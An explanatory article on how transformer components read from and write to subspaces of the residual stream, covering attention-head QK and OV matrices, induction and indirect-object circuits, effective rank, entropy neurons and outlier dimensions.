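# How transformer components read from and write to subspaces of the residual stream

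## How the components of a transformer share one vector

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it scores each token in its vocabulary as a candidate for what comes next. Between input and output, layers of attention heads alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads carry information from one position to another, and MLPs transform the information at a single position. These components communicate only through the residual stream, which is a single vector at each position. Every head and every MLP takes its input from that vector and adds its output back into it.

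Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave this picture the form that later work uses. They rewrote the standard equations as equivalent ones with a separate term for each component's contribution, then used these to work out what some very small models had learned. They noted that much of the mathematics already existed, and their contribution was to use it to analyze trained models.

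### From the embedding to the prediction

Take one position, number $i$. The model looks up a learned vector for the token there and, in older designs such as GPT-2, adds a second learned vector for the position itself. The result, $x_i^0$, is a column of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the width of the stream. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and on which a good deal of this research still runs, has $d = 768$. Each head in the first layer computes a vector of that same width, and the model adds all of them to $x_i^0$. The first MLP reads the sum, computes another vector of width $d$, and the model adds that as well. Every further layer repeats the procedure, so after layer $\ell$ the stream is

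$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(\sum_{h} a_i^{k,h} + m_i^{k}\Big),$$

where $a_i^{k,h}$ is what head $h$ of layer $k$ writes at position $i$, and $m_i^k$ is what the MLP of that layer writes. (Constant bias vectors, where a model has them, count as part of the layer that adds them.) In GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads and one MLP each, the final stream is the embedding plus 156 writes.

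The equality is exact, but it only accounts for what each component wrote. It does not make the model linear, because what a head in layer 9 writes depends on the stream it read, and therefore on everything written to the stream before it.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the stream into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum of writes, and multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the sum of the products, each write adds its own share to the final logits, leaving aside a final normalisation step. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this decomposition term by term.

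*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gives an example of this sum with two heads that act one after the other, each attending to a single position. The first head copies from position $j$ to position $i$ and from $j'$ to $i'$. The second then copies from $i'$ to $i$. The stream at $i$ now holds eight embedding terms: the token and position embeddings of $i$, those of $j$ transformed by the first head's matrix, those of $i'$ transformed by the second head's, and those of $j'$ transformed by both. A third head could use any of these terms if its weights respond to the directions in which they lie.

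### One attention head

A head has four learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, each of shape $d$ by $d_{\text{head}}$. In GPT-2 small $d_{\text{head}}$ is 64. From the stream at each position the head computes three short vectors, a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q^T x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K^T x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V^T x_j.$$

The head takes the dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j \le i$ and divides it by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ to get an attention score. A softmax over $j$ turns the scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The head then averages the values $v_j$ using these weights, maps the average back to full width with $W_O$, and adds the result, $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, to the stream at $i$.

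Substituting the definitions removes the short vectors altogether:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad a_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j,$$

with $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^T$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V^T$, both of shape $d$ by $d$. (Papers differ on which factors they transpose.) The QK matrix settles where a head reads from, and the OV matrix settles what it does with what it finds there. Elhage and colleagues illustrate how separate the two jobs are with a thought experiment. Run a model without MLPs once and record every attention pattern; then run it again with those patterns held fixed. In the second run, normalisation aside, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens. All the nonlinearity of the heads sits in the choice of where to attend.

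Many recent models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. This makes the effective QK matrix change with the distance between the query and key tokens, but doesn't affect the OV matrix.

### One MLP neuron, and the normalisation step

An MLP is a collection of neurons, in GPT-2 small 3,072 per layer. Neuron $u$ has an input vector $w_{\text{in}}$ and an output vector $w_{\text{out}}$, both of width $d$. It takes the dot product of the stream with the first, adds a bias, passes the number through a nonlinear function $g$, and writes the second vector scaled by the result:

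$$n_u = g(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x_i + b_u), \qquad \text{write} = n_u\, w_{\text{out}}.$$

The MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' writes, plus a constant. Each neuron reads the stream along one fixed direction and writes to it along another. *Weight Patching* (2026) treats single neurons and whole attention heads as the same kind of unit because both add to the stream.

Newer models change some details of these components, but the components still add their output to the stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the common variants: grouped-query attention, in which several heads share their keys and values; gated MLPs, in which a neuron multiplies two readings of the stream together; and mixtures of experts, in which only some of a layer's MLPs run on a given token.

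Before each read, the model normalises a copy of the stream. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the $d$ numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant and adds another. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear map, and one can fold it and the learned constants into the reader's weights. Only the division depends on the input. It multiplies everything the reader receives by one common factor, so it changes the stream's overall scale but not the proportions between the writes. That factor depends on all the writes together and differs from layer to layer, which Elhage and colleagues concede makes it hard to compare the importance of routes that pass through different layers. Some current models use a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which omits the subtraction.

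Current designs normalise only the input to each component, not the stream itself, so the stream remains an exact sum of everything written to it. The earliest transformers instead normalised the stream after each addition, which rescaled everything written before, so the plain sum does not hold for them.

### Adding, as against giving each sender a slot

The attention heads in a layer add their outputs into the same vector, although textbook descriptions of attention can suggest that each head has its own place in it. Those descriptions stack the results of all heads in a layer into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into blocks, one per head, and showed that the procedure equals multiplying each head's result by its own block and adding up the products. The heads' results therefore occupy separate slots only inside the layer,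 not in its output.

Addition doesn't preserve which component wrote what. If two components leave the total $(5, 1)$ in a two-dimensional stream, they may have written $(5, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, or $(2, 3)$ and $(3, -2)$, and no later component can tell which from the total alone. A transformer that appended each output instead of adding it would keep the outputs separate, but its vector would grow with every component. GPT-2 small, with its embedding and 156 writes, would need more than 120,000 numbers per position instead of 768. (Some experimental transformers do reserve slots, on a smaller scale.) In an ordinary transformer, two writes stay distinguishable only to the extent that training has given them different directions, and the stream has a limited number of independent directions. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber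 the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one.

### The linear algebra

Questions about who can receive what from whom are therefore questions about directions, and a few standard notions settle them. A small matrix is enough to show all of them:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The column space of a matrix is the set of all outputs it can produce. For $M$, this is the vertical axis. The rank is the number of independent directions in the column space, which is one for $M$. The null space is the set of inputs that the matrix sends to zero. For $M$, these are the multiples of $(4, -3)$, since $3 \cdot 4 - 4 \cdot 3 = 0$. Adding any multiple of $(4, -3)$ to an input therefore doesn't change the output.

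Orthogonal projection onto a subspace keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace and removes the remainder, which is at right angles to the subspace. The output of $M$ depends only on a vector's component along the unit vector $(0.6, 0.8)$. Projecting $(2, 1)$ onto this direction gives $(1.2, 1.6)$, which has length 2. The remainder, $(0.8, -0.6)$, lies in the null space, so $M$ maps it to zero.

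The singular value decomposition carries out this analysis for any matrix. It writes

$$M = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^T,$$

where the $v_k$ are input directions of length one, all at right angles to each other, the $u_k$ are output directions with the same property, and each $\sigma_k$ is a positive strength. The number of terms equals the rank. The example has a single term, with input direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, output direction $(0, 1)$ and strength 5: the input $(2, 1)$ has a component of 2 along the input direction, and $M$ returns 5 times that along the output direction. Each term is a singular component, a little device that measures one direction and writes another.

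In GPT-2 small, a head's OV matrix is 768 by 768, but its rank is at most 64 because everything it transmits passes through 64 numbers. The same limit holds for the QK matrix. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) stress in *Formulation*, a set of course notes, that the subspaces these matrices span are fixed once training ends. The input changes how a head mixes positions, but not which directions the head can respond to (its read subspaces) or write in (its write subspace).

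### Two circuits that serve as test cases

A circuit is a group of components that together produce some behaviour. Two circuits come up often in work on the residual stream because, in both, an early head has to pass a specific piece of information to a later one.

The first is induction. Suppose a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" and now reaches "Harry" again. The next token is probably "Potter", and predicting it this way takes two heads. A previous-token head, in an early layer, attends from each token to the one before it, so at the position of "Potter" it writes into the stream that the preceding token was "Harry". A later induction head has a key at "Potter" that includes this information, and its query at the second "Harry" matches that key. The head therefore attends to "Potter", and its OV matrix copies that token towards the output. One layer of attention cannot do this, because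 the second head needs what the first one wrote. Elhage and colleagues found the mechanism in two-layer attention-only models. They also tested it on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions.

A follow-up, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), argues that induction heads play a large part in how models of all sizes learn from their context. Newer evidence from larger models supports this, at least for artificial tasks. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), setting the output of all induction heads to zero reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting synthetic token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model lost much of its performance but stayed above chance. Removing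 the same number of other heads had little effect on any of the models.

The second circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced how GPT-2 small does this. The method was to replace the outputs of chosen heads with the outputs those heads produce on sentences with other names, and measure how the logits changed. Information passes through three main stages.

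- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where. Two induction heads, fed by previous-token heads, supply much the same signal by the longer route.
- Inhibition heads (S-inhibition heads in the paper, S for subject) act at the last token, "to". They attend to the second "John" and copy the signal to the end of the sentence.
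- Name-mover heads, also at the last token, attend to earlier names and copy whichever name they attend to into the output. The inhibition heads' writes enter their queries and turn their attention away from "John", which leaves "Mary".

The signal from the inhibition heads mostly encodes a position in the sentence, and only partly the name itself. Wang and colleagues measured this with the logit difference, the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John", which averaged 3.55 on their sentences. It fell to 2.45 when they replaced the inhibition heads' outputs with those from a sentence with the same layout but random names. It fell to −0.99 when they kept the repeated name but changed its earlier position, so "John" now scored higher than "Mary". Inverting both the name and the position signals lowered it to −3.16.

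The full circuit has 26 heads and by itself recovers 87 per cent of the model's logit difference, which is why later work relies on it so heavily. But the account is incomplete. Knocking out the name-movers reduced the model's logit difference by only 5 per cent, because backup heads took over their role, and a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model very differently. Wang and colleagues also left the MLPs unexplained, though the model fails at the task when all MLPs after the first are removed. In GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they again found a small set of heads acting directly on the output, but some of those heads did not attend to the two names.

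## What a component reads and what it writes

A component reads the stream $x$ by multiplying it by a fixed matrix $R$. If two streams differ only by a vector in the null space of $R$, then $Rx$ is the same for both, and nothing the component computes from it can depend on the difference. The read subspace is therefore the row space of $R$, which is the orthogonal complement of the null space. The component writes by multiplying an internal vector by a matrix $W$ and adding the product to the stream, so its write subspace is the column space of $W$. A constant bias shifts every write by the same vector, so it adds no direction in which writes vary between inputs.

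### The four subspaces of an attention head

A head has three readers, $W_Q^T$, $W_K^T$ and $W_V^T$, and one writer, $W_O$. Its read subspaces are therefore the column spaces of $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and its write subspace is the column space of $W_O$. In GPT-2 small each of these matrices has 64 columns, so each subspace has at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions. The query is zero exactly when the stream is orthogonal to all 64 columns of $W_Q$, so at least 704 independent directions cannot affect it. Together, the three read subspaces cover at most 192 dimensions. The other 576 or more affect the head only through the normalisation step.

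An attention head reads its query from the position it will write to, and its keys and values from the positions it may attend to. In the induction circuit, the previous-token head's write at "Potter" must lie at least partly in the induction head's key subspace, or the induction head will not attend to that position. The identity of "Potter" must lie in the value subspace, or the head cannot copy it. Information that lies only in the value subspace cannot draw attention to its position, but the head will move it if other information there does.

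When $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ all have full rank, the same four subspaces appear in the singular value decompositions of the head's QK and OV matrices. The output directions $u_k$ of the QK matrix span the query subspace, and its input directions $v_k$ span the key subspace. For the OV matrix, the $v_k$ span the value subspace and the $u_k$ span the write subspace.

### The basis inside the head

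The four matrices contain more numbers than the head's behaviour depends on. Take any invertible 64 by 64 matrix $B$, replace $W_O$ with $W_O B$, and replace $W_V$ with $W_V (B^{-1})^T$. The OV matrix becomes

$$W_O B\,\big(W_V (B^{-1})^T\big)^T = W_O B B^{-1} W_V^T = W_O W_V^T,$$

which is what it was before. The same substitution, with a matrix of its own, works for queries and keys. If $B$ is a rotation, then $(B^{-1})^T = B$, and the substitution simply rotates both factors in the same way. None of the subspaces moves, because the columns of $W_O B$ are combinations of the columns of $W_O$ and the other way round.

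The 64 numbers in a value vector therefore have no individual meaning on the stream. The seventh, for example, is an accident of training, since an equivalent head could have any other combination in its place. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, requires that a score for the connection between two components stay the same under such rotations. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, relied on this freedom when they removed one singular component from a head of GPT-2 small. They set its strength to zero, then split the edited OV matrix back into an output and a value matrix so that the model could run, giving each factor the square root of every remaining strength. The new factors need not resemble the trained ones, but their product is the trained OV matrix with only that component removed.

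Rotary position encoding removes much of this freedom for queries and keys, but none of it for values and outputs. It rotates pairs of coordinates between the query and key factors, so $B$ and $B^{-1}$ cancel only if $B$ commutes with those rotations. In a typical design, this means $B$ can only rotate and rescale each pair of coordinates separately.

Grouped-query attention makes groups of heads share key and value subspaces. According to the dimensions listed in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024), LLaMA2 70B has a stream of 8,192 dimensions and 64 heads per layer, which share only 8 key matrices and 8 value matrices. The eight heads in a group therefore have the same key subspace and the same value subspace, each of 128 dimensions, but each head has its own query subspace and write subspace. They can attend to different positions and write in different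 directions, but the values they read from any given position are the same 128 numbers. Across the layer, the value subspaces cover at most 1,024 (8 × 128) of the stream's 8,192 dimensions, and the same limit applies to the key subspaces. Without sharing, 64 separate value matrices could cover the whole stream.

### Neurons, and layers made of neurons

For an MLP neuron, the read subspace is the line along $w_{\text{in}}$ and the write subspace is the line along $w_{\text{out}}$. In GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, the 767 dimensions orthogonal to $w_{\text{in}}$ do not affect the neuron. The nonlinear function between reading and writing determines how far the neuron writes along $w_{\text{out}}$, but cannot move the write off that line. A neuron in a gated MLP, such as those in the LLaMA2 models, reads along two directions, so its read subspace is two-dimensional,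 but its write subspace is still a line.

The phrase "low-rank interface" fits a head or a neuron but not a whole MLP layer, which has enough neurons to read from and write to every direction in the stream. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per layer for 768 dimensions, and LLaMA2 7B has 11,008 for 4,096. In GPT-2 small, any 768 linearly independent input vectors span the stream, so the layer can respond to every direction unless training has confined all 3,072 input vectors to a smaller subspace. The same reasoning applies to the output vectors and the directions the layer can write in.

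In most models without unusual head sizes, the dimensions of an attention layer's heads add up to exactly the width of the residual stream. GPT-2 small, for example, has twelve heads of 64 dimensions each and a stream of 768 dimensions. An attention layer can therefore write to the whole stream only if its heads' write subspaces are fully independent. If any two overlap, there is some direction that no head in the layer can write to.

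### Picking out one writer

Suppose the stream has three dimensions. Writer A sends 2 along $(1, 0, 0)$ and writer B sends 5 along $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, so the stream contains

$$(2, 0, 0) + (3, 4, 0) = (5, 4, 0).$$

A reader along $(1, 0, 0)$, A's write direction, receives 5, but only 2 of that comes from A and the other 3 comes from B. A reader along $(0.8, -0.6, 0)$ receives $0.8 \cdot 5 - 0.6 \cdot 4 = 1.6$. All of this comes from A, because B contributes $0.8 \cdot 3 - 0.6 \cdot 4 = 0$.

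So the best direction for reading A is not the direction in which A writes. It depends on what else is on the stream, and a reader that has to ignore B does better to tilt away from A until it stands at right angles to B. The tilt has a price. The second reader picks up only 80 per cent of A's signal, and scaling the reading up by 1.25 to recover the full 2 also scales up anything a third writer has left along that direction. In general the factor is $1/\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two write directions. At ten degrees it is almost 6. A single reader in $d$ dimensions can silence at most $d - 1$ independent directions in this way, and a large model has far more writers than that. (What happens to the leftovers is the subject of "Virtual weights that do no useful work".)

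A head reads 64 dimensions, so it can do more than a single neuron. If its value subspace contains the first two axes of the example, the head receives both 5 and 4, and a suitable OV matrix can recover B's signal as $4/0.8 = 5$ and A's as $5 - 0.75 \cdot 4 = 2$. This works only if no other component wrote to those axes, because the stream doesn't record which component wrote a signal. A reader's weights can match a signal to its source only because training shaped readers and writers together.

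### How much of a subspace a component uses

Rank counts a direction with singular value 0.001 the same as one with singular value 100, so a component may strongly use far fewer directions than its rank indicates. An OV matrix of rank 64, for example, may produce nearly all of its output through a few singular components. Merullo and colleagues found that in some cases where one head of GPT-2 small passed a signal to another, one or two of the 64 singular components carried most of it.

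One way to count them is the effective rank. Divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, treat the resulting fractions $p_k$ as probabilities, and take the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2. Singular values of 9 and 1 give about 1.4, although the ordinary rank is still 2.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, applied this measure to the vectors that whole layers write while a model processes text. They collected 10 million vectors of each type, subtracted the mean, and computed the singular values. In layer 15, the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, the attention output had an effective rank of about 2,500, roughly 60 per cent of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. The stream itself had an effective rank of 3,611. Their middle-layer results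 for other models follow.

| Model and text | Stream width | Attention output | MLP output | Stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, mixed English | 768 | 515 | 703 | 656 |
| Pythia-160m, mixed English | 768 | 434 | 594 | 662 |
| Pythia-2.8b, mixed English | 2,560 | 1,670 | 2,252 | 2,327 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English | 2,560 | 1,122 | 1,485 | 990 |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 4,096 | 2,356 | 3,558 | 3,140 |
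| Qwen3-8B, code | 4,096 | 2,410 | 3,495 | 2,000 |

In every row, attention writes into fewer dimensions than the MLP, so this difference looks robust. The paper's broader claim, that MLP outputs and the stream stay at around 90 per cent, has exceptions. In Qwen3-4B the MLP output reaches only 58 per cent, and the stream falls below the attention output. The stream also falls below the attention output in Qwen3-8B on code. The stream can have a lower effective rank than the attention output, even though it is a sum that includes that output, because effective rank measures how evenly strength is spread across directions. A few very strong directions can lower it without removing anything from the others.

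In a second test, Wang, Ge and colleagues measured how many directions the model needs. They kept only the strongest singular directions of an activation in the same Llama layer and compared the model's prediction loss with the loss after deleting the activation entirely. For the attention output, keeping 39.1 per cent of the dimensions was enough to undo over 99 per cent of the increase in loss caused by deletion. The MLP output needed 95.3 per cent of its dimensions, and the residual stream needed 96.9 per cent.

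They trace much of the narrowing to the output matrices. Before these matrices act, the heads' results already vary more in some directions than in others, and the matrices shrink the weak directions further. Their intuitive explanation is that the heads' write subspaces overlap. If the heads' dimensions only just add up to the full width of the residual stream, any overlap leaves some directions that no head writes to. The pattern also appears in models without grouped-query attention, such as GPT-2, so sharing values between heads cannot be its only cause.

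Low rank matters to anyone who trains sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and describe each activation as a sum of a few of them. Many of the directions are never used. When Wang, Ge and colleagues initialised the directions inside the strongly used subspace and also changed the optimiser, the unused share of a dictionary of a million directions fell from 87 per cent to below 1 per cent. They call the link between low rank and unused directions a correlation whose mechanism is still open.

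On a single input, a component may use even less. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that weights have no effect on an input if they read from directions absent from its activations. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into rank-one pieces, and trained the split so that each input needs as few pieces as possible. The pieces in attention layers typically span several heads. So although the architecture gives each head a 64-dimensional write subspace, the unit that does a recognisable job may be a direction that several heads write to jointly.

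### Writes that the unembedding barely registers

Effective rank takes into account how strongly a component writes, but not whether any later component responds. That response also depends on the reader's weights, so a weak write can have a large effect if the weights in its direction are large, and even a strong write has little effect if they are close to zero. The clearest examples involve the unembedding, which is the last component to read the residual stream. In GPT-2 small it maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 logits, so it has enough outputs to respond to every direction. Two papers from 2024 nevertheless showed that trained models write heavily in directions to which the unembedding hardly responds.

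Cancedda took the singular value decomposition of the unembedding in the LLaMA2 models and called the 5 per cent of input directions with the smallest singular values "dark". In LLaMA2 13B that is 256 of 5,120 dimensions. Some heads and MLPs have output weights that point largely into this subspace. To test whether these components were useless and training had pushed their output to where it could do no harm, Cancedda removed the dark part from the output of one MLP at a time and measured the loss on 405 prompts. This made little difference for most layers of the 13B model. For the MLP in layer 3, however, the loss stayed high no matter how many of the other directions he kept, and recovered only when he kept the dark ones too.

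The explanation lies in the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when the head has nothing to fetch. Many heads then put that weight on the first token of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. In LLaMA2 13B, the layer-3 MLP writes a very large vector at that token, almost entirely in dark directions, which the unembedding barely reads. Later heads respond to this vector by attending to that token, and the last few layers erase the vector before it can affect the unembedding. Cancedda checked this by exchanging the dark parts of the stream between different texts. This changed every position except the first, where all texts have the same content. The dark directions then no longer made a special difference to the loss, but filtering the first position alone brought the difference back.

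Neurons in the last MLP layer are harder to explain, because only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after them. Earlier work had found a few such neurons in GPT-2 with large output vectors but little direct effect on the logits. Gurnee and colleagues had named them entropy neurons because changing their activation altered how spread out the predictions were. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explained how they work. The singular values of GPT-2 small's unembedding drop sharply to near zero at about the 755th of 768, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to the dozen or so directions after the drop.

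Those writes change the length of the stream. If its visible part has length 3 and a neuron adds a part of length 5.2 at right angles to it, the total length becomes 6, and the final normalisation divides by twice as much as before. Leaving biases aside, this halves every logit difference, which lowers the model's confidence but keeps the tokens in the same order. For example, if the logits of two candidate tokens differed by 2, they now differ by 1, and the softmax gives probabilities of 73 and 27 per cent instead of 88 and 12.

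Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by fixing a neuron's activation at its average, once letting the normalisation scale change in response and once holding it at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two versions had about the same effect on the loss. For six entropy neurons, the effect was much smaller when the scale was held, in some cases a small fraction of the full effect. They also found entropy neurons in other models, up to the size of LLaMA2 7B.

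This limits the definition of a read subspace. The part of the stream orthogonal to a component's read directions has no effect through the component's matrix, but it still affects the scale of the component's input, which depends on the whole stream. This effect is not always negligible. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of measuring how much each head in GPT-2 small contributes directly to the logit of the correct token. One froze the scale, as is common practice, and the other removed the head's output and recomputed the scale. The frozen estimates were off by 49 per cent of the average effect.

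They also fine-tuned the GPT-2 models to work with a fixed constant in place of the division, so that neurons could no longer act through it. In GPT-2 medium, the three strongest entropy neurons then had no effect on the loss. This supports Stolfo and colleagues' account, but the fine-tuning itself explains part of the change, because the neurons also lost much of their effect in a control model that had the same fine-tuning but kept its normalisation. The model with the fixed constant was more confident than the original and less well calibrated.

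The same experiment shows that most attention sinks in GPT-2 medium do not need a very large write. The first token's vector grows to a length of about 3,600 in the original model but stays between 300 and 500 in the altered one. With this much shorter vector, the share of heads that place at least 30 per cent of their attention on the first token fell only from 55 to 45 per cent. These length measurements do not show whether the sinks still depend on the direction of the write.

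Writing to directions where the unembedding barely responds only sometimes regulates confidence. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined directions from sparse autoencoders that lie mostly in this near-null space. Removing some of them changed the spread of the predictions much more than removing random ones, and the change shrank when the normalisation was held fixed. Removing others had a negligible effect on the spread. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, before and after post-training, so these neurons do not seem to explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models.

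## Why the stream's coordinates are arbitrary, and where trained models depart from this

Researchers describe the residual stream in terms of directions and subspaces because the architecture gives its individual coordinates no meaning of their own. One can change every number in a transformer's stream, adjust the weights to match, and get a model with the same output on every input. However, trained models place very large values on a few fixed coordinates. The evidence so far suggests that this is mostly due to how training updates the weights.

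### The symmetry

Normalisation aside, components have access to the stream only through their reading and writing matrices, and these can absorb a change of coordinates. Take any invertible $d$ by $d$ matrix $T$, and let the stream hold $Tx$ where it used to hold $x$. Replace every reader $R$ with $RT^{-1}$ and every writer $W$ with $TW$. If $n$ is the component's internal vector, then

$$(RT^{-1})(Tx) = Rx, \qquad Tx + (TW)\,n = T(x + Wn).$$

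The component receives exactly what it received before, by the first equation, so it computes the same $n$. The stream after the write is again $T$ times the original, by the second equation. The embedding also writes to the stream and the unembedding reads from it, so the same argument applies from the first layer to the logits, which do not change. A head's OV matrix becomes $T W_{OV} T^{-1}$.

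Suppose one component writes 10 along $(1, 0)$ and another reads along the same direction. A rotation of the stream can turn the write into $(6, 8)$. The same rotation turns the reading vector into $(0.6, 0.8)$, so the second component still reads $0.6 \cdot 6 + 0.8 \cdot 8 = 10$. The signal is now spread over two coordinates instead of one, but no component behaves differently.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that if the original coordinates are linearly independent over the inputs, then for almost any choice of $T$ no coordinate of one stream is proportional to any coordinate of the other, even though the two networks compute the same function and each stream is an exact linear function of the other. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect two separately trained models to agree coordinate by coordinate.

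The substitution fails inside an MLP, because each neuron passes its own number through the nonlinear function. If that function sets negative numbers to zero, it turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. But rotating $(1, -1)$ by 45 degrees first gives $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns $(1, -1)$. The neurons therefore form a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture or the training makes special. The residual stream has no such function acting on its coordinates, as *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) points out.

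### How much of the symmetry survives normalisation

Without normalisation, $T$ can stretch the stream as well as rotate it. For example, if we multiply the first coordinate by 100, $(10, 5)$ becomes $(1000, 5)$, and changing a reader's vector from $(1, 1)$ to $(0.01, 1)$ keeps its dot product with the stream at 15. With RMSNorm, this change no longer compensates for the stretch, because RMSNorm divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. The length grows from about 11 to 1,000, so the dot product after normalisation falls to about a ninetieth of its value before the stretch.

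RMSNorm limits the possible changes of coordinates to rotations (which in this literature include reflections) and uniform changes of scale. Rotations preserve length, so RMSNorm divides by the same number before and after. However, its learned constants depend on the coordinates, so one has to fold them into the weights of the components that read from the stream before rotating. *QuaRot* (2024), a compression method, does this.

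LayerNorm's mean subtraction removes the stream's component along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, and a general rotation would move that direction elsewhere while LayerNorm went on removing the old one. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, get round this by moving the subtraction from the readers to the writers. They multiply the embedding and every output matrix by

$$M = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T,$$

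where $\mathbf{1}$ is the all-ones vector. After that no component writes along the all-ones direction, LayerNorm reduces to RMSNorm, and any rotation works. The model loses nothing, since no reader responded to that direction in the first place. So LayerNorm does single out one direction, but that direction makes the same angle with every axis and gives no reason for one coordinate to stand out from the rest.

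The whole model has to use the same rotation, because each layer adds its output to what earlier layers wrote to the stream. Ashkboos and colleagues wanted a different rotation for each block, so they had to insert an extra matrix into the path between blocks to convert from one set of coordinates to the next.

To make models smaller, they rotated each block's stream so that its coordinates lined up with the directions of greatest variation, then deleted the coordinates with the least. Only the deletion introduces error, because the rotation leaves the model's output unchanged. With a quarter of the coordinates deleted and no retraining, LLaMA2 70B kept 96 per cent of its average accuracy on five benchmarks. Its perplexity (the exponential of the prediction loss, so lower is better) rose from 3.32 to 4.60. They had first tried deleting the columns with the smallest norm from the original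 matrices, but perplexity rose above 1,000 after only a few deletions. Trained models do have directions that can be removed, but these do not line up with the coordinates in which the weights are stored.

### Outlier dimensions

If the axes are arbitrary, a strong feature should spread over all of them, with about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length on each. But Tim Dettmers had reported that certain coordinates in large transformers held values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated what was breaking the symmetry between coordinates in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*.

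They used a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of width 1,280. Following Dettmers, they counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its absolute value exceeded 6 anywhere in a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 outlier dimensions.

The threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so they also used kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For the stream at one token, with $\mu$ the mean of its coordinates,

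$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j - \mu)^4}{\Big(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j - \mu)^2\Big)^2}.$$

A vector with everything on one coordinate has a kurtosis close to $d$. Without a privileged basis, the expected kurtosis is 3, the average for normally distributed coordinates. This is because the coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space are very nearly normally distributed, and so are those of a sum of features that each have their own random direction. A kurtosis well above 3 therefore implies a privileged basis, but there may still be one when the kurtosis is 3, because features whose strengths are themselves normally distributed would also produce that value.

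The activations' kurtosis was far above 3 in the model's own coordinates but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, so the heavy tails were specific to the original axes.

Elhage and colleagues then tested the possible causes. They trained a model with LayerNorm replaced by a version of RMSNorm that has a single learned constant, which made the forward computation independent of the choice of axes. This model performed as well as the original, and its tails were, if anything, heavier. They next tested numerical precision. Computers lose digits when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features on separate coordinates. When they rotated the weights of the finished model, its test loss, about 3.02, rose on average by much less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

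Precision could still have mattered during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the components. One model used the same rotation for every component, and the other used a separate rotation for each read and each write. Both reached essentially the same loss as the baseline, and the kurtosis of their streams was almost exactly 3.

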